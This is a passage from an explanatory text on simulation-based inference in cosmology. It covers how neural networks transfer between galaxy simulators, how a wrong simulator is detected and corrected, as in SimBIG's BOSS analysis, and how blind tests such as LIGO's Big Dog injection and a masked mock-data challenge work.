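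CAMELS includes several galaxy-formation codes with different recipes, among them IllustrisTNG, SIMBA and Astrid. For each of these three, 1,000 simulations vary the matter density, the clustering amplitude and four numbers that set the strength of feedback. A network trained on one code therefore learns from many strengths of feedback but only one recipe. *The CAMELS-CROCODILE Simulation Suite* (Nagamine, Oku and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison that shows how much the recipes differ. In IllustrisTNG and Astrid, about 10% of ordinary matter ends up more than 3 million light-years from the dark matter it started beside. In SIMBA, about 40% does.

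### What transferred between codes

*Cosmology with one galaxy?* (Villaescusa-Navarro, Ding and colleagues, 2022) reports the single-galaxy experiment that Meskhidze describes. The researchers gave a network up to 17 properties of one simulated galaxy, such as its stellar mass, heavy-element content and rotation speed. On new IllustrisTNG simulations, the network estimated the matter density to about 10%. A plausible physical reason is that galaxies in a universe with more matter contain more dark matter, so they rotate faster for the same mass of stars. The network could not estimate the clustering amplitude at all.

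Then the team took networks trained on IllustrisTNG galaxies and tested them on SIMBA galaxies, and the other way round. In most cases the networks failed to recover the matter density. Switching from neural networks to decision trees did not help, and neither did using only three of the galaxy properties. Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues think the main reason is that the properties of the two codes' galaxies overlap too little for a network trained on one set to work on the other.

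Echeverri, Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues (2023), in a follow-up also called *Cosmology with one galaxy?*, repeated the test with Astrid and a fourth code, Magneticum. No network was reliable on all the codes, but most of the error came from a minority of galaxies. The network trained on Astrid was off by more than 2.6 times its stated uncertainty for 11% of IllustrisTNG galaxies, 26% of SIMBA galaxies and 30% of Magneticum galaxies. If the errors followed a bell curve of the stated width, fewer than 1% of galaxies would have errors that large.

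Without these galaxies the results improved a lot, though the networks still failed on Magneticum simulations with a high matter density. Researchers cannot filter real galaxies this way, because identifying the bad ones requires the true answer. But the worst cases tended to have properties that were unusual among the training galaxies, so a density-based detector might find some of them. Training a network on two codes together did not improve its results on a third. Echeverri and colleagues suggest that such a network may first identify which code made a galaxy and then apply the rule for that code.

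Maps of total matter transferred better between simulators. Most of that matter is dark matter, which feedback does not move directly. In *Robust marginalization of baryonic effects for cosmological inference at the field level* (2021), a network trained on IllustrisTNG maps recovered both cosmological parameters from SIMBA maps, with average errors of 3.9% for the matter density and 2.6% for the clustering amplitude. It failed completely on the feedback parameters, but this matters less because those parameters mean different things in the two codes.

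Networks had recovered both the matter density and the clustering amplitude in tests with two codes, IllustrisTNG and SIMBA. When *The CAMELS project* (2023) added a third code, Astrid, a network trained on IllustrisTNG maps still recovered the matter density but failed on the clustering amplitude.

Results for whole catalogues of galaxies depended on which simulation code produced the training data. In *Learning cosmology and clustering with cosmic graphs* (2022), networks trained on IllustrisTNG gave values too high on SIMBA, and those trained on SIMBA gave values too low on IllustrisTNG. *Robust Field-level Likelihood-free Inference with Galaxies* (2023) used only the galaxies' positions and velocities along one direction. A network trained on Astrid recovered the matter density from the other codes' simulations, but networks trained on SIMBA or IllustrisTNG did not. Echeverri and colleagues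 note that Astrid's galaxies are the most varied, which may make it a better training set.

Later work has mostly confirmed that properties shaped by gas and stars transfer badly. *Learning the Universe* (2024) found this for the brightness and colours of galaxies, and attributed it to the subgrid recipes. Liao, Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Cosmology with one galaxy*, replaced the network with a short formula for the matter density, which a computer search found in IllustrisTNG galaxies. The form of the formula also worked in Astrid, and less well in SIMBA and another code, Swift-EAGLE, but its coefficients had to change with the code. For example, one coefficient was 4.71 for Astrid and 14.88 for SIMBA. This is a serious obstacle to using the formula on real galaxies, because researchers can only fit the coefficients with galaxies from universes of known matter density,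 and only simulators can supply those.

In the newest of these tests, Nagamine and colleagues took a network trained on IllustrisTNG galaxy catalogues and applied it, without retraining, to simulations from a code that models feedback differently. The network failed to recover either cosmological parameter, and its posteriors were overconfident. Most of the failures were in simulations that contained more galaxies than any in the training set. Within the training range, the error in the matter density was only 1.5 times its usual size. Much of the trouble therefore seems to come from extrapolation, which researchers can detect by counting galaxies, but the smaller error within the training range would be harder to notice.

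### Finding the scales at which a simulator fails

Cosmologists already expect simulations to fail first on small scales. Akhmetzhanova, Cuesta-Lazaro and Mishra-Sharma (2025), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Cosmology with Scale-Dependent Normalizing Flows*, developed a way to find where the trouble begins. They took Astrid as the model under test and treated IllustrisTNG and SIMBA as two imaginary real universes. The method has three steps:

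1. Blur each Astrid map by a random amount, and train a network to compress it to 40 numbers that are informative about the parameters. The network also receives the amount of blurring, so a single network covers all scales.
2. Train a normalizing flow to learn how probable each set of 40 numbers is at each level of blurring, over all the parameter values in the simulations. Statisticians call this probability the *evidence*.
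3. Compute the evidence for maps from another code and rank each one among Astrid maps. If the codes matched, the average rank would be the 50th percentile.

They trained on 13,500 maps. For the comparison, they used 405 maps from each code, made from 27 simulations with the same parameter settings but different initial ripples. This imitates a real survey divided into patches, which all belong to the same universe.

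The three codes' maps of total matter looked alike under the heaviest blurring, which removed structures smaller than roughly 15 million light-years, and still looked alike when the limit was about 5 million. On the finest scales, below a million light-years, SIMBA's average rank fell to about the 20th percentile and IllustrisTNG's only to about the 45th. In maps of gas, SIMBA and IllustrisTNG already stood out from Astrid at about 5 million light-years, and both fell below the 20th percentile on the finest scales.

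A single map at the 20th percentile would not be alarming, because one Astrid map in five ranks lower, but an average that low over many maps is convincing. Even if each of the 27 simulations counted as only one independent patch, chance would move a matching code's average only about 6 points from 50. SIMBA's average of 20 is therefore a clear mismatch, but IllustrisTNG's 45 is not.

Akhmetzhanova and colleagues also measured how far the cosmological posteriors were from correct coverage, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 0.5. With heavy blurring, this error was below 0.05. On the finest scales, it rose to about 0.1 for total matter and 0.15–0.25 for gas. The estimates generally got worse as the maps became less familiar, so a cosmologist could use the ranks to decide which scales to leave out.

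She could not use them to tell how wrong her answer was. The gas maps from IllustrisTNG looked more familiar than SIMBA's but produced the larger bias. Feedback can alter a map much as a change in the clustering amplitude would, and a network's estimate of the amplitude will then be wrong even though the map looks normal, as with the offset of 0.3. Akhmetzhanova and colleagues regard this as a limit on all methods that detect unfamiliar data. They recommend combining kinds of observation that feedback affects differently. They have tested their method only on small simulated volumes, without the defects of a real survey.

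### When simulators share their assumptions

All the tests between codes face the objection that simulators may agree because they share assumptions. Nagamine and colleagues provide evidence of this in IllustrisTNG, SIMBA and Astrid. In all three, the strength of the winds that blow gas out depends on properties of the whole galaxy or its halo. The groups also tuned their feedback to match similar observations of nearby galaxies, and two of the three codes descend from the same program.

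The shared assumptions go beyond feedback. The original CAMELS simulations all have the same density of ordinary matter, the same expansion rate, massless neutrinos, and dark energy that never changes. A network could transfer perfectly between them and still be wrong about a universe that differs in one of these respects. Likewise, if five groups had written simulators for the instrument with the offset and all had left the offset out, a network trained on any one simulator would pass tests on the other four.

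The best reply is that the objection applies only when a network passes the test. A network that gives wrong answers on another plausible simulator is not ready for real observations, regardless of what the two simulators have in common. The one-galaxy networks did well on new simulations from the codes they were trained on, and their errors appeared only when they were tested on simulations from other codes.

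The value of a pass depends on how the simulators differ, so researchers can choose ones that differ in the respect they doubt. Nagamine and colleagues' code sets the strength of feedback according to the gas around each exploding star, using detailed simulations of the bubbles that such explosions blow. They did not tune it to the properties of whole galaxies. In small and medium halos, its star formation efficiency is still within 10% of IllustrisTNG's, and shared tuning cannot easily explain that agreement. In the largest halos it forms up to 2.5 times as many stars, which shows that the two codes' treatments of black holes disagree there.

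Observations can also show whether the simulators cover the right range. Feedback weakens the clustering of matter on small scales, by up to 27% in IllustrisTNG but only a few per cent in Nagamine and colleagues' standard model. Across many simulations, the size of this effect is related to how much ordinary matter remains in massive halos. Astronomers can estimate that amount in real galaxy clusters and check whether it falls between the simulated values. If it does, they have a reason to trust the range beyond the simulators' agreement with each other.

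This does not help with assumptions about gravity or dark energy that every simulator shares. For those, Cruz-Martinez and colleagues recommend dividing the data along physical lines, for example by fitting a model to the microwave background and using it to predict later epochs. The present expansion rate fails this test, because the value predicted from the microwave background disagrees with direct measurements. Cosmologists still argue about whether the cause is new physics or a mistake in one of the measurements.

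The same would happen with the offset of 0.3 if the researcher bought a second instrument that did not have it. With 100 measurements from each, the averages would differ by 0.3 ± 0.14, which could be due to chance. With 400 from each, the difference would be 0.3 ± 0.07, and she would know that one instrument was wrong, but not which one.

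## Correcting for a wrong simulator

It is best to fix a wrong simulator, but researchers often can't, because a failed check rarely shows which part is at fault, and a more realistic simulation may take too much computing. They can still change the analysis so that the fault does less harm. Members of the SimBIG project detected a problem and corrected for it in their wavelet analysis of the BOSS galaxies.

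### Two warning signs

In *Galaxy Clustering Analysis with SimBIG and the Wavelet Scattering Transform*, Régaldo-Saint Blancard, Hahn and colleagues (2023) reduced each galaxy catalogue to 3,677 numbers. They trained about 2,000 networks to turn these numbers into a posterior for five cosmological parameters, and averaged the ten best. In the usual calibration test, the stated uncertainties were about right for three of the parameters and too large, and therefore conservative, for the matter density and the clustering amplitude.

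The team then tried the networks on three sets of catalogues from SimBIG's mock challenge, a common test for all the project's analyses:

- TEST0 has 500 catalogues from the same simulator as the training data. It uses 100 new gravity simulations, all with the same cosmological parameters, and five settings of the galaxy recipe for each.
- TEST1 has 500 catalogues made from the same 100 gravity simulations. A different program finds the halos, by linking particles that lie close together, and a simpler recipe with six adjustable numbers instead of nine places the galaxies.
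- TEST2 has 1,000 catalogues from AbacusSummit, a separate and more detailed collection of gravity simulations, with a third program to find the halos. The galaxy recipe is the one used in training.

For each catalogue, the team subtracted the true value of a parameter from the network's estimate and divided by the stated uncertainty. If the choice of simulator did not matter, the results would have the same distribution in all three sets. Four of the parameters met this test. But the estimates of the clustering amplitude were too high on average in TEST1 and too low in TEST2, so the team could not correct them by adding a constant.

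They first tried discarding small scales, where simulators differ most. Once they had removed patterns smaller than about 100 million light-years, the three distributions agreed for the clustering amplitude too.

The second warning was that networks that did equally well on simulated catalogues gave very different posteriors for the real BOSS galaxies. Removing the small scales made the disagreement worse. The team then averaged 50 networks instead of 10, but still declined to draw any cosmological conclusions.

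Training controls a network's output only for data like the simulations, so disagreement of this kind suggests that the real data are out-of-distribution. Pierre and colleagues turned it into a score:

D = average of KL(q_i‖q_j) over all pairs of different networks

Here q_i is the posterior from network i, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and was also used in the proof about the training loss. For two bell curves of equal width, it is half the squared distance between their centres, with distance measured in standard deviations.

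Suppose three networks estimate the clustering amplitude as 0.79, 0.80 and 0.81, each with an uncertainty of 0.025. The score is 0.16. If the estimates were 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85 with the same uncertainty, the score would be 4. Some disagreement is normal, so Pierre and colleagues divide the score for the real data by the average score for simulated catalogues.

Pierre and colleagues also found more direct evidence that the real data were unusual. Some combinations of the 3,677 numbers hardly vary from one simulation to another. When the team plotted three of these, the BOSS galaxies lay clearly outside the cloud of simulations.

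### The repair in two steps

Huang, Bharti and colleagues (2023) explain in *Learning Robust Statistics for Simulation-based Inference under Model Misspecification* why changing the statistics can help. A wrong simulator may be able to match some statistics of the data but not others. Suppose a researcher fits a bell curve to lopsided data. If she describes the data by their mean and lopsidedness, no setting of the bell curve will match, because bell curves are symmetric. If she uses the mean and variance instead, some setting will match both, although the model is just as wrong.

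Pierre and colleagues first removed the statistics on which simulators disagree. TEST0 and TEST1 have the same cosmological parameters, so a difference between them must come from the way the simulators find halos and place galaxies. For each statistic, the researchers compared the averages in the two sets:

difference = |average in TEST0 − average in TEST1| / standard deviation

The difference was as large as 12 for some statistics. Pierre and colleagues dropped every statistic with a difference above 1, which removed just under half and left 2,073. Most of the dropped statistics described small scales. But unlike the earlier cut, this one kept some small-scale information, in statistics that relate small patterns to larger ones.

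*Inductive Biases in Field-Level Cosmological Inference from Galaxy Catalogs* (2026) applies a similar idea to galaxy properties. It trains networks on one set of simulations and tests them on others to find which properties remain informative when the simulations change.

After the first step the networks were much less sensitive to the choice of simulator, but they still disagreed about BOSS. In the second step, Pierre and colleagues therefore trained an extra network, η, to transform the remaining statistics before the main network saw them. They adapted the method from Huang and colleagues, who add a penalty to the usual loss:

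loss = −Σ log q(θ_i|η(s_i)) + λ × penalty

The first term rewards a transformation that keeps information about the parameters. The penalty is large if the transformed observation lies far from the transformed simulations. To compute it, the researchers give each pair of points a similarity, which is 1 if the points coincide and falls towards 0 as they separate. For a single observation,

penalty = 1 + (average similarity between simulations) − 2 × (average similarity of the observation to the simulations)

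The easiest way to make this zero is to map every catalogue to the same point. All the similarities are then 1, but the statistics carry no information, so the posterior equals the prior. The number λ sets the balance between keeping information and matching the simulations.

Pierre and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.001 to 1,000. With a weak penalty, the networks still produced different posteriors for BOSS. The differences shrank sharply as λ approached 1, and with a much stronger penalty all the posteriors collapsed to the prior. They chose λ = 1, the smallest value at which the networks' posteriors agreed.

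They also had to make sure that the transformation discarded some information. If it were reversible near the real observation, the main network could learn to undo it. They checked this afterwards and found that small changes to the statistics in about 60% of directions had no effect on the output.

With only the first step, the networks still gave different results for BOSS. With only the second, they gave nearly identical posteriors for BOSS but remained biased on catalogues from other simulators. Agreement between networks is therefore weak evidence that their results are correct.

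### The revised measurement

The table gives the median for each parameter, with its 68% interval, and the range of values in the training simulations.

| Parameter | Simulated range (middle) | Original, all scales | Small scales removed | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matter density | 0.1–0.5 (0.30) | 0.27 (+0.04, −0.03) | 0.24 (+0.03, −0.02) | 0.32 ± 0.02 |
| Clustering amplitude | 0.6–1.0 (0.80) | 0.83 ± 0.03 | 0.75 ± 0.05 | 0.80 ± 0.02 |
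| Density of ordinary matter | 0.03–0.07 (0.05) | 0.051 ± 0.004 | 0.050 (+0.004, −0.005) | 0.051 ± 0.004 |
| Expansion rate | 0.5–0.9 (0.70) | 0.73 ± 0.06 | 0.74 ± 0.07 | 0.71 ± 0.04 |
| Variation of initial ripples with size | 0.8–1.2 (1.00) | 1.06 (+0.06, −0.07) | 1.08 ± 0.05 | 1.02 ± 0.04 |

The repair raised the estimated matter density from 0.27 to 0.32 and lowered the estimated clustering amplitude from 0.83 to 0.80. The revised uncertainties are smaller, although the revised analysis uses fewer statistics. Pierre and colleagues explain that the individual networks are about as precise as before, but the original average had a large uncertainty because it combined networks whose estimates differed.

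A conventional power spectrum analysis of BOSS gives a matter density of 0.32 ± 0.03 and a clustering amplitude of 0.72 (+0.10, −0.09). The revised values are consistent with these and are more precise, by a factor of 1.4 for the matter density and 3.1 for the clustering amplitude.

The analysis without small scales and the revised analysis both passed the tests on other simulators, but they give matter densities of 0.24 and 0.32. The difference is several times the revised analysis's uncertainty, even though both use the same galaxies. So a repair that works on the test catalogues can still leave the real matter density uncertain. The revised analysis has the better disagreement score, but Pierre and colleagues used that score to choose λ, so it isn't independent evidence that the repair worked.

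### Can a repair hide the problem?

The second step trains a network to discard whatever makes the real galaxies look different from the simulated ones. If the difference comes from a real effect missing from the simulations, this step removes the evidence for it. Suppose that gravity is slightly stronger at some distances than Einstein's theory predicts, and that this pushes some wavelet statistics outside the simulated range. The penalty would train the network to discard those statistics. The revised analysis could still estimate the matter density assuming the standard theory is right, but it would be a poor test of the theory.

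This seems acceptable if the team publishes the original mismatch alongside the repaired result, as happened here. Anyone can still look up the 2023 warning and investigate its cause. The first step is also less open to the objection than the second, because it compares two simulators without using data from the real galaxies. It could therefore discard a discovery only by accident.

A repair can also hide a fault. When the instrument from the previous section had both an offset of 0.3 and extra noise, the answer was wrong by 2.9 times its uncertainty, but only the variance revealed a problem. If a researcher removes the variance from her statistics, the data will look ordinary and her networks will agree with one another, but the answer will be just as wrong.

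As a precaution, Pierre and colleagues kept TEST2 out of the first step, and the revised analysis gave consistent results on it. They also picked one TEST2 catalogue at random, treated it as the real sky and repeated the repair. The new posterior was closer to the truth than the old one, especially for the clustering amplitude.

Pierre and colleagues worried most that the penalty would bias the results. With only one real observation, it tends to pull that observation towards the centre of the simulations, and the parameter estimates towards the middle of their ranges. All five revised values are within 0.02 of the middle of their range. This need not be a bias, because other measurements also put the matter density near 0.3 and the clustering amplitude near 0.8. To check, they repeated the analysis with simulations whose matter density ran only from 0.1 to 0.4, which moved the middle from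 0.30 to 0.25, and the estimate did not shift with it.

That is good evidence for the matter density. They did not report the same test for the clustering amplitude, the parameter that had caused the trouble. TEST2 can't substitute for that test, because its true clustering amplitude is 0.808 and the middle of the range is 0.80, so a correction that simply pulled every estimate towards the middle would appear to work. A harder test would use catalogues from another simulator with a clustering amplitude of, say, 0.65.

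Evidence from other problems is less encouraging. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore, 2025) tested a similar penalty on four problems, including an epidemic and the spectra of stars. On a measure of coverage where 0 is correct and negative numbers mean overconfidence, the method with the penalty scored between −0.24 and −0.48. This was hardly better than an ordinary network, which scored between −0.29 and −0.45. The comparison shows that pulling data towards the simulations isn't enough to make the uncertainties right. It doesn't show that the BOSS result is overconfident, because the tests used recommended settings instead of choosing the penalty's strength by the disagreement between networks.

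Pierre and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks. Choosing λ takes a lot of computing, because they have to train several networks for each value. The transformation suits only one observation, so testing it on a hundred catalogues as if each were the real sky would mean training it a hundred times. After the transformation, nobody can say which patterns in the galaxies determine the answer, which makes it harder to find the simulator's errors. They plan to try more restricted transformations that keep different scales separate, and say that their method is no substitute for a better simulator.

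### Letting the simulator vary

Other repairs leave the data unchanged and make the model more flexible. The table again uses the faulty instrument as a comparison, showing how various repairs would treat its 100 readings.

| Repair | Answer (truth: 0.5) | Error, in stated uncertainties |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 ± 0.10 | 2.9 |
| Remove the variance from the statistics | 0.79 ± 0.10 | 2.9 |
| Learn the extra noise | 0.79 ± 0.13 | 2.3 |
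| Allow for an unknown offset of typical size 0.3 | 0.73 ± 0.30 | 0.8 |
| Measure the offset with 100 readings of a known object | 0.49 ± 0.14 | 0.1 |

The unknown offset in the fourth row is a *nuisance parameter*, a number that the researcher doesn't care about but includes because it affects the data. The nine numbers in SimBIG's galaxy recipe are nuisance parameters when the aim is to measure the universe's contents. In the example, the researcher gives the offset a prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.3. The estimate hardly improves, but the uncertainty triples, so its range now includes the true value. More readings would not reduce the uncertainty much, because she could not learn the offset from them.

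Nuisance parameters are the only repair so far that helps with an error that leaves no trace in the data. They work only if someone has thought of the error and has a reasonable idea of its size.

Corrections for a wrong simulator can work well in practice. *Field-Level Inference from Galaxies* (2026) discusses a measurement of the preferred distance between galaxies, a relic of sound waves in the early universe. The conventional method of measuring it is very robust to wrong assumptions, partly because its flexible fit absorbs much of the error.

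The same flexibility can do harm if the nuisance parameters affect the data in a similar way to the quantity the researcher wants to measure. In *When precision exceeds fidelity*, Yantovski-Barth, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the mass of the black hole at the centre of the galaxy NGC 4697 from the motion of gas around it. Their five models all used the same simple, slightly inaccurate formula for the gas's brightness, but differed in how they described the stars, whose gravity also moves the gas.

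In the blurrier of two sets of observations, the gas motions could not separate the mass of the black hole from that of the innermost stars. Three of the models inferred the distribution of stars from these motions alone. In those models, changes to the distribution of stars compensated for the wrong brightness formula, which improved the fit but made the black hole's mass 22% to 66% too high. In the two models that took the distribution of stars from images, the bias was well under 1%.

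Comparing the models would not have revealed all of this, because all five share the wrong formula. Yantovski-Barth and colleagues instead worked out how sensitive each model's answer was to each data point:

shift in the answer = sum over data points of (sensitivity × misfit)

They estimated the sensitivities from 512 simulator runs per model, compared with about a million for the original analysis. To find the misfit, they held the other parameters fixed and let the gas's brightness take almost any shape. After they subtracted the resulting shift, each of the three models gave consistent results for the two sets of observations. The method corrects a fault only if someone suspects it and can model the faulty part more flexibly. They did not use it to test the assumption that the gas moves in circles in a thin disc.

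The star images protected two of the models because they provided outside information about the nuisance parameters. *ROBIN-PIP* (2026) proposes getting such information for galaxy surveys from separate, more realistic simulations, which would restrict how galaxies can be related to matter. If several sets of simulations were used, the final uncertainty would include some of the disagreement between them.

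### Modelling the error itself

Researchers who don't know what is wrong with their simulator can try to learn its error from real data. O'Callaghan and colleagues train a network on simulations, then use thousands of real observations to learn how much extra scatter would make the simulated data look like the real data. The two versions of their method scored between −0.04 and 0.19 for coverage on four test problems, so they were close to correct or somewhat too cautious. The learned scatter also shows where the simulator fails, and the parameters keep their physical meaning.

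The method needs more than about 100 real observations, so astronomers could use it for stars but not for a single map of the sky. Its results also depend on the kind of error that researchers allow for. Both versions allow for added scatter but not a systematic shift, so with the faulty instrument they would detect the extra noise but miss the offset, as in the third row of the table.

*Robust neural posterior estimation* can work with one observation. *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (Kelly, Frazier and colleagues, 2026) describes how it treats each observed statistic as a simulated one plus an error, which is usually small but occasionally very large. A second network learns which combinations of statistics the simulator tends to produce. The method then looks for plausible combinations near the observed one and passes them to the ordinary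 network. It also returns the probability that each statistic has a large error.

This is an advantage over the transformation that Pierre and colleagues used, because the researcher can see which statistics do not fit. With the faulty instrument, the method would flag the variance and largely ignore it. She would know that something was wrong but would still get an answer near 0.79.

Kelly and colleagues improved the method for simulators that often produce absurd results. In one model of a brain cell, 99.98% of simulations had at least one undefined statistic. Their version first runs a rough search for simulations that resemble the observation, then concentrates training on those. This made the results more stable and accurate in two artificial problems and one real one.

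*Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (Khoo, Prangle and colleagues, 2026) introduces minimum-distance summaries, which change only the statistics that go into a trained network. They are designed for datasets with many separate readings, some of them bad. If 20 out of 100 readings are too high by 8, the average is too high by 1.6. The method finds the value of the statistic that best explains the bulk of the readings, so the 20 bad ones have little influence. It is fast and needs no retraining, but it gets worse when a large share of the readings are bad. It also can't correct an error that affects every reading, such as all of them being too high by 0.3, because the bulk of the readings is then wrong too.

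In *Robust Simulation Based Inference*, Tomaselli, Ventura and Wasserman (2025) accept that the model is wrong and, instead of the true parameter value, estimate the one that brings the model closest to the real process. Their intervals contain this closest value at the stated rate even if the model is wrong. If an instrument's only fault is the offset, however, the closest value is 0.8, so a valid interval for it would usually miss the true value.

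Only the last repair in the table removes the offset. It requires an object whose true value the researcher already knows, to compare with the instrument's readings. O'Callaghan and colleagues say that such calibration data are often unavailable. Astronomers have them for some tasks, such as estimating redshifts from colours, because they can measure the redshifts of a sample of galaxies directly from their spectra. They cannot calibrate SimBIG's estimate of the universe's matter density this way, because they have no other universe whose density is known.

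## Planted signals and challenges with hidden answers

In cosmology, someone outside the analysis can create an artificial universe with a known density and give the analysts the data but not the density. SimBIG's test catalogues also had known answers, but the team could see those answers and keep adjusting its networks until the tests came out right. Analysts who cannot see the answer have to decide without it when their work is good enough, as they would with the real sky.

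The value of such a test depends on its rules. The people who hold the answer should take no part in the analysis. The data should have the defects of real data, because otherwise a method that works only on clean data will pass. In a search, the data should be such that they might contain no signal, because a team that knows a signal is present learns little about its false alarms by finding it.

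The organisers should also limit the number of attempts. A faulty method with a 30% chance of landing near the answer by luck on each attempt has an 83% chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts. They should publish the failures too, because if ten methods enter and the three that fail withdraw, readers will see seven successes out of seven.

### The Big Dog

In 2010, before anyone had directly detected a gravitational wave, physicists were recording data with LIGO's two detectors in the United States and the Virgo detector in Italy. According to LIGO's account, the analysts agreed in advance that a few colleagues could secretly add "zero, one, or maybe more" false signals. These colleagues would record what they had done in an envelope that would stay sealed until the searches were complete.

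On 16 September 2010 they moved the detectors' mirrors the way a passing gravitational wave would. The alert software picked up the signal within about a minute. In Nautilus' *The Astrophysicists Who Faked It*, Jonah Kanner, then a graduate student, recalls that its message woke him at 2:40 a.m. The signal rose in pitch, as expected when two black holes or neutron stars spiral together. It seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major, so the physicists called it the Big Dog. They alerted several robotic telescopes and the Swift satellite, but slides by Hayama (2011) report that none of the images showed an afterglow.

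Physicists next had to estimate how often noise alone would produce such an event. Because they cannot shield a detector from gravitational waves, they shift one detector's recording by more time than a wave needs to travel between the sites, then count the coincidences that remain. No real wave can line up in both recordings after such a shift. Abadie, Abbott and colleagues (2011), in *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence*, first tried 100 shifts. None produced an equally loud coincidence, but 100 shifts were only enough to show that noise would do so less than once in 23 years.

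They therefore took four months of data and tried every possible time shift in five-second steps, which gave them the equivalent of 200,000 years of noise. This time they found five coincidences at least as loud as the candidate, or one in 40,000 years. The search had covered three mass ranges and two combinations of detectors, so noise could have produced a candidate in any of six categories, which raised the final rate to about one in 7,000 years. For the 0.47 years of data searched, the probability of such a false alarm was 0.47/7,000, or about 0.007%.

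All five coincidences paired the candidate's own signal at Hanford with unrelated noise at Livingston, so they should count only if that signal was noise. When the team left out the eight seconds around the candidate, no coincidence was as loud as the candidate. The rate of one in 7,000 years is cautious because it includes all five.

The team also had to explain a loud glitch at Livingston nine seconds before the merger. Glitches of this type occurred 10 to 30 times a day. The signal swept through the detector's sensitive range in less than four seconds, so it did not overlap with the glitch. The team reanalysed the data with the glitch removed and concluded that the two were unrelated. Seismometers, microphones and magnetometers at the sites had recorded nothing that could account for the signal.

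A separate search, for short bursts, did not count the Big Dog as a detection. Hayama reports that the search estimated noise would produce such a signal once every 3.27 years, but its threshold was once every eight years.

According to LIGO, the collaborations drafted a paper announcing that they had detected gravitational waves from two merging black holes. An independent committee checked the work, and the collaborations' members voted unanimously that it was good enough to announce. On 14 March 2011, 300 of them gathered in Arcadia, California, and another 100 watched by video. Jay Marx opened the envelope and told them that the Big Dog signal was fake, according to slides by LIGO (2017).

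According to the envelope, the planted signal was meant to come from a neutron star and a black hole, but the paper had reported two black holes in a different part of the sky. Within hours the physicists traced the discrepancy to the software that had created the signal, which had used an outdated formula for the wave and flipped the signal's sign at one detector. Once they allowed for these two bugs, the analysis gave the right values. Anyone who had checked the analysis only against the envelope would have blamed the analysts for mistakes the organisers had made.

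The outdated formula also made the exercise an unplanned test of model misspecification, and the result suggests that an error in the model can spoil a measurement without preventing detection. The search found a signal that did not quite follow the analysts' model, but the analysts mistook a neutron star for a black hole. Abadie and colleagues report that, even before the envelope was opened, their estimates varied significantly with the choice of waveform model.

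### What the exercise tested

The exercise tested the software and the human parts of the process, including the night-time alerts, the committee and the vote. It also worked against wishful thinking because, according to the 2017 slides, anyone tempted to believe in a discovery or dismiss it as a fake had to consider that the opposite might be true.

The practice of planting signals led to suspicion when the first real one arrived in September 2015. In LIGO's *New Territory*, one member remembers concluding at once that somebody had injected a signal without flagging it.

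One planted signal cannot show how many signals a search misses. A search that finds only half of all such signals still has an even chance of finding the one that was planted. To measure the fraction found, Abadie and colleagues used software to add many simulated signals to the recorded data and counted how many they recovered at each distance. The rest of the run provided some evidence about false alarms. With the Big Dog removed, noise would produce an event like the loudest remaining one about once a year, and the team did not claim it as a detection.

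The figure of one in 7,000 years may have been correct, even though the event was not a gravitational wave. Shifting the recordings measures only how often unrelated noise coincides by chance, and the Big Dog was planted deliberately. The physicists had to rule out shared causes separately, and the only plausible one they could think of was a blind injection.

An earlier exercise went less smoothly. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence in LIGO and Virgo* (2010) describes a merger signal that the organisers happened to plant while earthquakes near Sumatra were shaking the ground at Livingston. The search discarded that period as too noisy, so the signal was missing from its main list of events. The analysts had planned to check the discarded periods for loud events, but the organisers revealed the answer first. The analysts investigated anyway and judged that they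 would probably have pursued the candidate. They may be right, but they made that judgment after learning that the signal was planted.

### The Beyond-2pt challenge

LIGO's organisers had to invent only the signal, because the detectors supplied real noise. Cosmologists who want a hidden matter density have to invent the whole universe. Krause, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *A Parameter-Masked Mock Data Challenge for Beyond-Two-Point Galaxy Clustering Statistics*, did this for methods that use more than conventional pair correlations. They offered three kinds of mock galaxy catalogue:

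- *Real space*: ten cubes, each twice as wide as those in SimBIG, with every galaxy in its true position.
- *Redshift space*: ten cubes in which each galaxy's own motion shifts its apparent position, as happens in surveys that infer distance from redshift.
- *Light cone*: one catalogue laid out like a survey of part of the sky, in which more distant galaxies appear as they were at earlier times.

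Seven teams entered eight analyses.

| Analysis | What it uses | Catalogues |
|---|---|---|
| BACCO | Power spectrum, predicted by a neural-network emulator | Real, redshift |
| Perturbation theory | Power spectrum and bispectrum, calculated with approximate equations | All three |
| Simulation-based inference | Power spectrum and bispectrum, with normalizing flows | Redshift |
| Nearest neighbours | Distances to the nearest galaxies, with an emulator | Redshift |
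| Density split | Clustering around dense and empty regions, with an emulator | Redshift |
| Field-level inference | The whole galaxy map | Real |
| Void sizes | Number of large empty regions of each size | Light cone |
| Void shapes | Arrangement of galaxies around empty regions | Light cone |

The organisers concealed the cosmological parameters and the details of the recipe that placed galaxies in halos. They revealed the general type of recipe and that the catalogues had no observational defects. They and the teams also agreed on a range for the parameters, because some emulators did not work outside it. Each team wrote down its choices and its criteria for being ready, then submitted one result per method. It then learned how far its estimates were from the truth. A team could reanalyse the data afterwards, but also had to show its original result.

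In redshift space, all five teams recovered the matter density and the clustering amplitude within their 68% regions. On the light cone, both void analyses recovered the matter density within their 95% intervals, and the perturbation-theory analysis also recovered the clustering amplitude. In real space, where the teams were given every other cosmological parameter, all three recovered the clustering amplitude at the 95% level.

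The organisers gave the field-level team more help than the others. Its method estimates the clustering amplitude together with the initial ripples in the matter, which take about 730,000 numbers to describe. For a first attempt on one cube, the organisers supplied the true ripples and then confirmed that the team's estimate was within twice its stated uncertainty of the true value. The team then analysed all ten cubes without the ripples. Its error bar was the smallest of the three in real space, partly because the team used a simpler description of the galaxies. After learning the answer, the team tried a more flexible description, which moved the estimate closer to the truth and widened the error bar.

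The simulation-based analysis followed SimBIG's methods, so its success is encouraging for the networks in earlier sections. However, its training simulations had an eighth of the volume of the challenge's cubes. This made its uncertainties larger than necessary, and a wider interval is more likely to contain the true value.

### How hard it was to pass

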